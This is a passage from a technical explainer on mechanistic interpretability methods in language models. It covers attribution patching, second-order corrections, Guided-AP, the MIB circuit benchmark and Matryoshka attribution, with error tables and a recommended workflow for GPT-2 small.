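g,  = torch.autograd.grad(M, a, create_graph=True)   # 16
Hd, = torch.autograd.grad(g * delta, a)              # -8
g * delta + 0.5 * delta * Hd                         # -16 + 4 = -12
```

With `create_graph=True`, PyTorch records the first backward pass so that a second pass can differentiate it. For a vector, the second call differentiates `(g * delta).sum()`. Some fast attention routines don't support second derivatives, so the model may need the "eager" version of attention.

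The correction is worth computing only if one product serves many activations. Correcting a single head takes two backward passes, while patching it takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang therefore describe computing a single product for all components at once and reading off each component's part. On Pythia-410M, plain attribution patching took them 0.8 seconds per prompt, and adding the correction raised this to 2.2 seconds.

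A shared product can make the score for a single neuron less accurate. In the toy network, if the product covers both the neuron and the direct path from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the neuron's part of the correction is 8 instead of 4, because it includes half of the interaction between them. The corrected score is then −8, the same size as the integrated-gradients score when the whole layer moves together, but the true effect of patching the neuron alone is −12.

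Random signs can remove the interactions. If $\delta$ keeps its sign for both components, the neuron's correction is 8, and if one sign flips, it is 0. The average is 4, which is correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tests a version of this method that draws new random signs for each product. The estimates are noisy, especially when components interact strongly.

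### How accurate the corrected scores are

Zhang and Wang compared the methods with real patches in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. The metric was the log-probability of the right word. For indirect objects they swapped names, and for factual completion and choosing a later year they replaced one token with a random one. Their main measure takes the five components with the largest true effects, averages the absolute errors of their scores, and divides by the range of the true effects. In this table it is a percentage:

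| Model and task | Plain gradient | One-step correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
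| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |

The correction worked well on indirect objects in most models and much less well on facts. On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled after one step. This happens when the curvature at the starting point doesn't last. For the function $1-e^{-5x}$ from the discussion of integrated gradients, the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 5 by $x=1$, but the true rise is 0.993. Half the second derivative at 0 is −12.5, so the corrected prediction is −7.5, which is less accurate and has the wrong sign.

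Dividing the swap into $K$ equal steps and computing a new gradient and correction at the start of each one reduces the error. On this function, the prediction is 0.786 with five steps and 0.947 with ten, so the error falls from 0.21 to 0.05. This is close to the theoretical rate, which is proportional to $1/K^2$. On Pythia, five steps reduced the error to 18.0%, slightly below the plain gradient's.

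By completeness, integrated gradients that move one head at a time should converge to the exact patch effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, so curvature can't easily explain it. The estimates and the reference patches may have differed in some other way, such as numerical precision or which positions changed.

Median errors over all components were much lower than those for the top five. For attention heads they fell from 4–7% to about 1% with one correction step. MLP neurons gave different results depending on where Zhang and Wang took the gradient:

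| Neuron site | Model | Plain gradient | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nonlinear function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| After the nonlinear function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Before the nonlinear function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| After the nonlinear function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

A patch has the same effect at either site, so taking the gradient at the neuron's output reduces the error more than the correction does. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

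GIM, which halves products and softens the softmax in the backward pass, had a larger top-five error than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 model-task pairs. But in a smaller test on Pythia-410M, its median error over all heads was 2.6%, versus 4.4% for the plain gradient. Both results can hold if GIM improves the score of a typical head but overestimates the few heads with large effects. That would fit its focus on joint effects, and a method can be useful for finding circuits even if it predicts single patches poorly.

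### Which scores to distrust

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, and called an estimate bad if it was off by more than 50%. About 16% of the estimates were bad. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

Many false alarms are acceptable if the next step is a real patch, and most of the score's mistakes involve activations that have little effect. In the quarter of activations with the smallest effects, both terms of the ratio are close to zero. In each of the other three quarters, a randomly chosen bad estimate scored higher than a randomly chosen good one more than 97% of the time.

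In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, with a score 4.4 times too small. Patching only the top 20 heads by gradient score would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32, well above the threshold, flagged the head, and the correction raised its score to a little over half the true effect and its rank to 12th.

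Correcting only the flagged components also saves compute. On GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. Zhang and Wang also give an upper bound on the error that remains after correction. The bound depends on how fast the Hessian changes, which they estimated from three points along each swap. With this estimate, the bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so it isn't guaranteed in practice.

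### Learning the errors from a few real patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) estimates the errors without second derivatives. Its method, Guided-AP, starts from the observation that many components on a prompt are wrong in the same direction. For one layer of MLP neurons on one prompt, it works like this:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
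2. Patch the sampled neurons and subtract each estimate from the measured effect.
3. Take the median of these errors and add it to the score of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the patching budget on the neurons with the largest scores.

The median matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and −0.40, the median is 0.03 and the mean is −0.054, so using the mean would shift most scores the wrong way. The sample also has to be representative. Using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the error on two tasks in Gemma 2 9B.

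With 256 patches per layer of 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP had 17 to 26% less error on Gemma 2 9B than patching the highest-scoring neurons for the same running time. On Qwen3-32B, it had 14 to 18% less. Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. For indirect objects, reducing the error to 1% of the total effect took 16.4 seconds per layer when patching the highest-scoring neurons and 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. For subject-verb agreement, 32 ordinary patches were enough and took 0.4 seconds, less than Guided-AP.

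Adding the same number to every unmeasured score doesn't change their order, except possibly when they are ranked by absolute value. The method therefore improves estimates of effect size but does little to find a component that the gradient missed. Both approaches already recovered the ten largest effects almost perfectly.

A second version estimates each attention head's typical error from a few prompts and uses it to correct the average effect over many others. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the calibration patches went to heads with large scores on those particular prompts, so the estimated errors were not typical. Where the correction helped, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much compute as calibration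 used.

### Looking for what the gradient missed

Patching only the top of a ranking can't reveal important activations near the bottom, so Kramár and colleagues designed a test for these. They set aside the highest-scoring activations, 1,024 in their example, and patch many random subsets of the rest, each subset all at once. For each activation, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. If the average is −0.52 with the activation and −0.50 without it, the activation's own effect is probably about −0.02.

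A *t*-test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any remaining activation. More subsets give a tighter bound. Each forward pass provides information about every activation, so the test needs far fewer passes than patching activations one by one. It takes the least compute for effects averaged over many prompts, because each pass can use a different prompt.

The test assumes that the effects of the activations in a subset roughly add up, so strong interactions between them bias the results. But because it doesn't use gradients, it can detect activations that the gradient ranking misses when a softmax is saturated.

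Kramár and colleagues also tried their methods on unrelated fragments of text, where a patch changes much more than one detail, but they tested only one pair. On that pair, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important activations than on carefully matched sentences.

### Scoring whole circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MIB, judges a ranking by the circuits it produces. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each circuit size, it keeps the top-ranked components or connections and corrupts the rest, as in the EAP-IG experiments. Written as a formula, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

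$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. The benchmark plots $f$ against circuit size, as a fraction of the model, and reports two areas:

| Measure | Area | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| CPR, integrated circuit performance ratio | under the faithfulness curve | as high as possible |
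| CMD, integrated circuit-model distance | between the curve and 1 | 0 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including behaviour that hurts its performance.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so a ranking can be compared with that circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution patching with integrated gradients beat plain attribution patching and most other methods. Ranking connections gave better circuits than ranking whole components, and patching with values from a matched input worked better than other common replacements. A method that learns which parts to keep also did well.

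Faithfulness can exceed 1, which distorts both measures. A circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's suppressing heads can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, which raises its CPR. CMD penalises this difference, but Edin and colleagues object that CMD also penalises correct discoveries. A method that gives the suppressing heads large absolute scores will add them to the circuit early, which lowers the faithfulness of its small circuits.

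Arora and colleagues point out another flaw in CPR. The benchmark tests circuits with as little as 0.1% of the model, but half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. Circuits below 1% of the model account for only 1% of the range, so CPR hardly rewards a method for finding the small circuits that people can study.

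### Gradients compared with learned masks

Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues (September 2026), learns a ranking by training. Every component has a score $s_i$, initially zero. At each step, the method draws a random circuit size $k$ and gives component $i$ a mask value of

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is the number that makes the mask values add up to $k$. A component with a mask of 0.7 outputs 70% of its own computed value and 30% of its corrupted value. The method measures how well the masked model does the task and uses the gradient to update the scores. Since $k$ keeps changing, the training favours a ranking that works at every size.

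Arora and colleagues prove that the first update is equivalent to a form of gradient attribution, gradient times activation difference, computed in the masked model and shifted by a constant. Averaging one update over circuit sizes gives a form of integrated gradients. Later updates can account for how the components work together, which a score computed once for each component cannot.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In Arora and colleagues' tests, it significantly outperformed integrated gradients, GIM, AttnLRP and a ranking by real single patches. The last comparison is the most informative because real patches have no approximation error, so even exact single effects are evidently not enough to build the best circuits as measured by CPR.

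A CPR of 5.6, averaged over circuit sizes, means that the circuits favored the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. CMD, for which 0 is best, is never less than CPR minus 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6. They do the task very well, but they don't reproduce the full model's behavior.

Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness. It measures how often a circuit scores the right answer above the corrupted one, with equal weight for each tenfold change in circuit size. Integrated gradients did much better on this measure. Matryoshka attribution was ahead or close behind, depending on whether the ranking covered whole components, neurons or SAE features. Drawing small circuit sizes more often during training put Matryoshka attribution ahead of integrated gradients on compactness, but lowered its CPR.

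The rankings differed mainly in where they placed MLP blocks. Weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in much the same order as Matryoshka attribution but ranked MLP blocks differently. Real patches, expected gradients and AttnLRP gave rankings closer to those of Matryoshka attribution. Training a mask is therefore probably less useful for ranking only the heads for a task than for ranking the MLPs as well.

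### Effects that single patches miss

The effects of intervening on components one at a time need not add up to the effect of intervening on them together. In the toy network, the individual effects of the neuron and the direct path total 24, but their joint effect is 16. When components are redundant, their individual effects add up to less than the joint effect. A complete account would require testing every combination of components, which would take $2^{156}$ runs for the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small.

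In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) looked for such redundancy in transformers with four layers and 20 components, trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For each component, Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with the fall in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The test lists were longer than any in training. Over nine or ten training runs, the mean rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but 0.27 for sorting, and one sorting model had a correlation of −0.18.

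Heads with large gradients but small individual effects, which Ye calls Gradient Bloats, were mostly in the second layer. Heads with small gradients but large effects, called Hidden Heroes, were mostly in the last layer. Removing one Bloat from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Each model had about 3.5 Bloats, so adding their individual effects would predict a fall of about 11 points. The actual fall was about four times that, which is strong evidence of redundancy. Ye reports a 14-fold excess by comparing the joint fall with the average for a single head.

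The paper's case against gradient attribution is weaker. Ye measured the size of gradients with respect to the *weights*, which resembles saliency, so these correlations do not directly apply to attribution patching. Calling the second-layer heads bloat is also doubtful, because removing the top two Bloats from the sorting models did more damage on average (25.4 points) than removing the top two Heroes (13.9 points). Large gradients may have been a reasonable sign that these heads mattered as a group.

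### When the patch itself is a poor reference

A patch can put the model in a state that no input produces. With $r_0$ at 2, the toy neuron is always 1, but patching it to 0 leaves the rest of the network with $r_0 = 2$ and $a = 0$. The same problem occurs in a language model when one head has its corrupted value and the heads around it have clean values. The patch correctly measures how the network responds to that combination, but the response may depend on behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

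Backup heads can also hide the importance of the head being patched. A researcher who suspects this can hold the later heads at their clean values and patch again.

Very small effects can also be lost in rounding. The Guided-AP experiments used 32-bit patches as the reference. Recomputing the final readout in 64-bit arithmetic reduced the improvement on Gemma 2 9B from 17–26% to 10–23%. Individual neurons in a model of that size have such small effects that even the reference measurements, which are treated as exact, contain some rounding error.

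Tests on whole circuits need a control, because removing any large set of components damages a model. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks. For most of their tasks, removing the circuit clearly hurt accuracy more than removing the random set. For a Boolean logic task the difference was small, even though the circuit contained largely the same components from one example to the next. The control is limited when circuits are large, because a circuit with 20 of a model's 26 MLP blocks leaves only six for the random set.

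### A working order

For one pair of sentences in GPT-2 small, with 2,016 head addresses, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Screen.** Compute attribution-patching scores for every address, in both directions. This takes two forward and two backward passes. If the analysis includes neurons, take their gradients after the nonlinear function.
2. **Flag.** Compute reliability scores, and mark addresses above about 0.3 along with those where the activation changes a lot but the gradient is almost zero. For queries and keys, recompute the softmax as AtP* does.
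3. **Measure the shortlist.** Patch the highest-scoring and flagged addresses, perhaps 100 in all, and report the measured effects in place of the estimates. If the flagged addresses keep turning out to matter, lower the threshold and continue.
4. **Sample the rest.** Patch 100 addresses drawn at random from those left over. If none has a large effect, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3% of the rest do. That could still be nearly 60 addresses, so a stronger claim needs the random-subset test.
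5. **Patch the shortlist together.** Compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects and with the effect of a matched random set, using sentences that played no part in choosing the shortlist.

The whole procedure takes a little over 200 forward passes for the pair, about a tenth of the number needed to patch every address.
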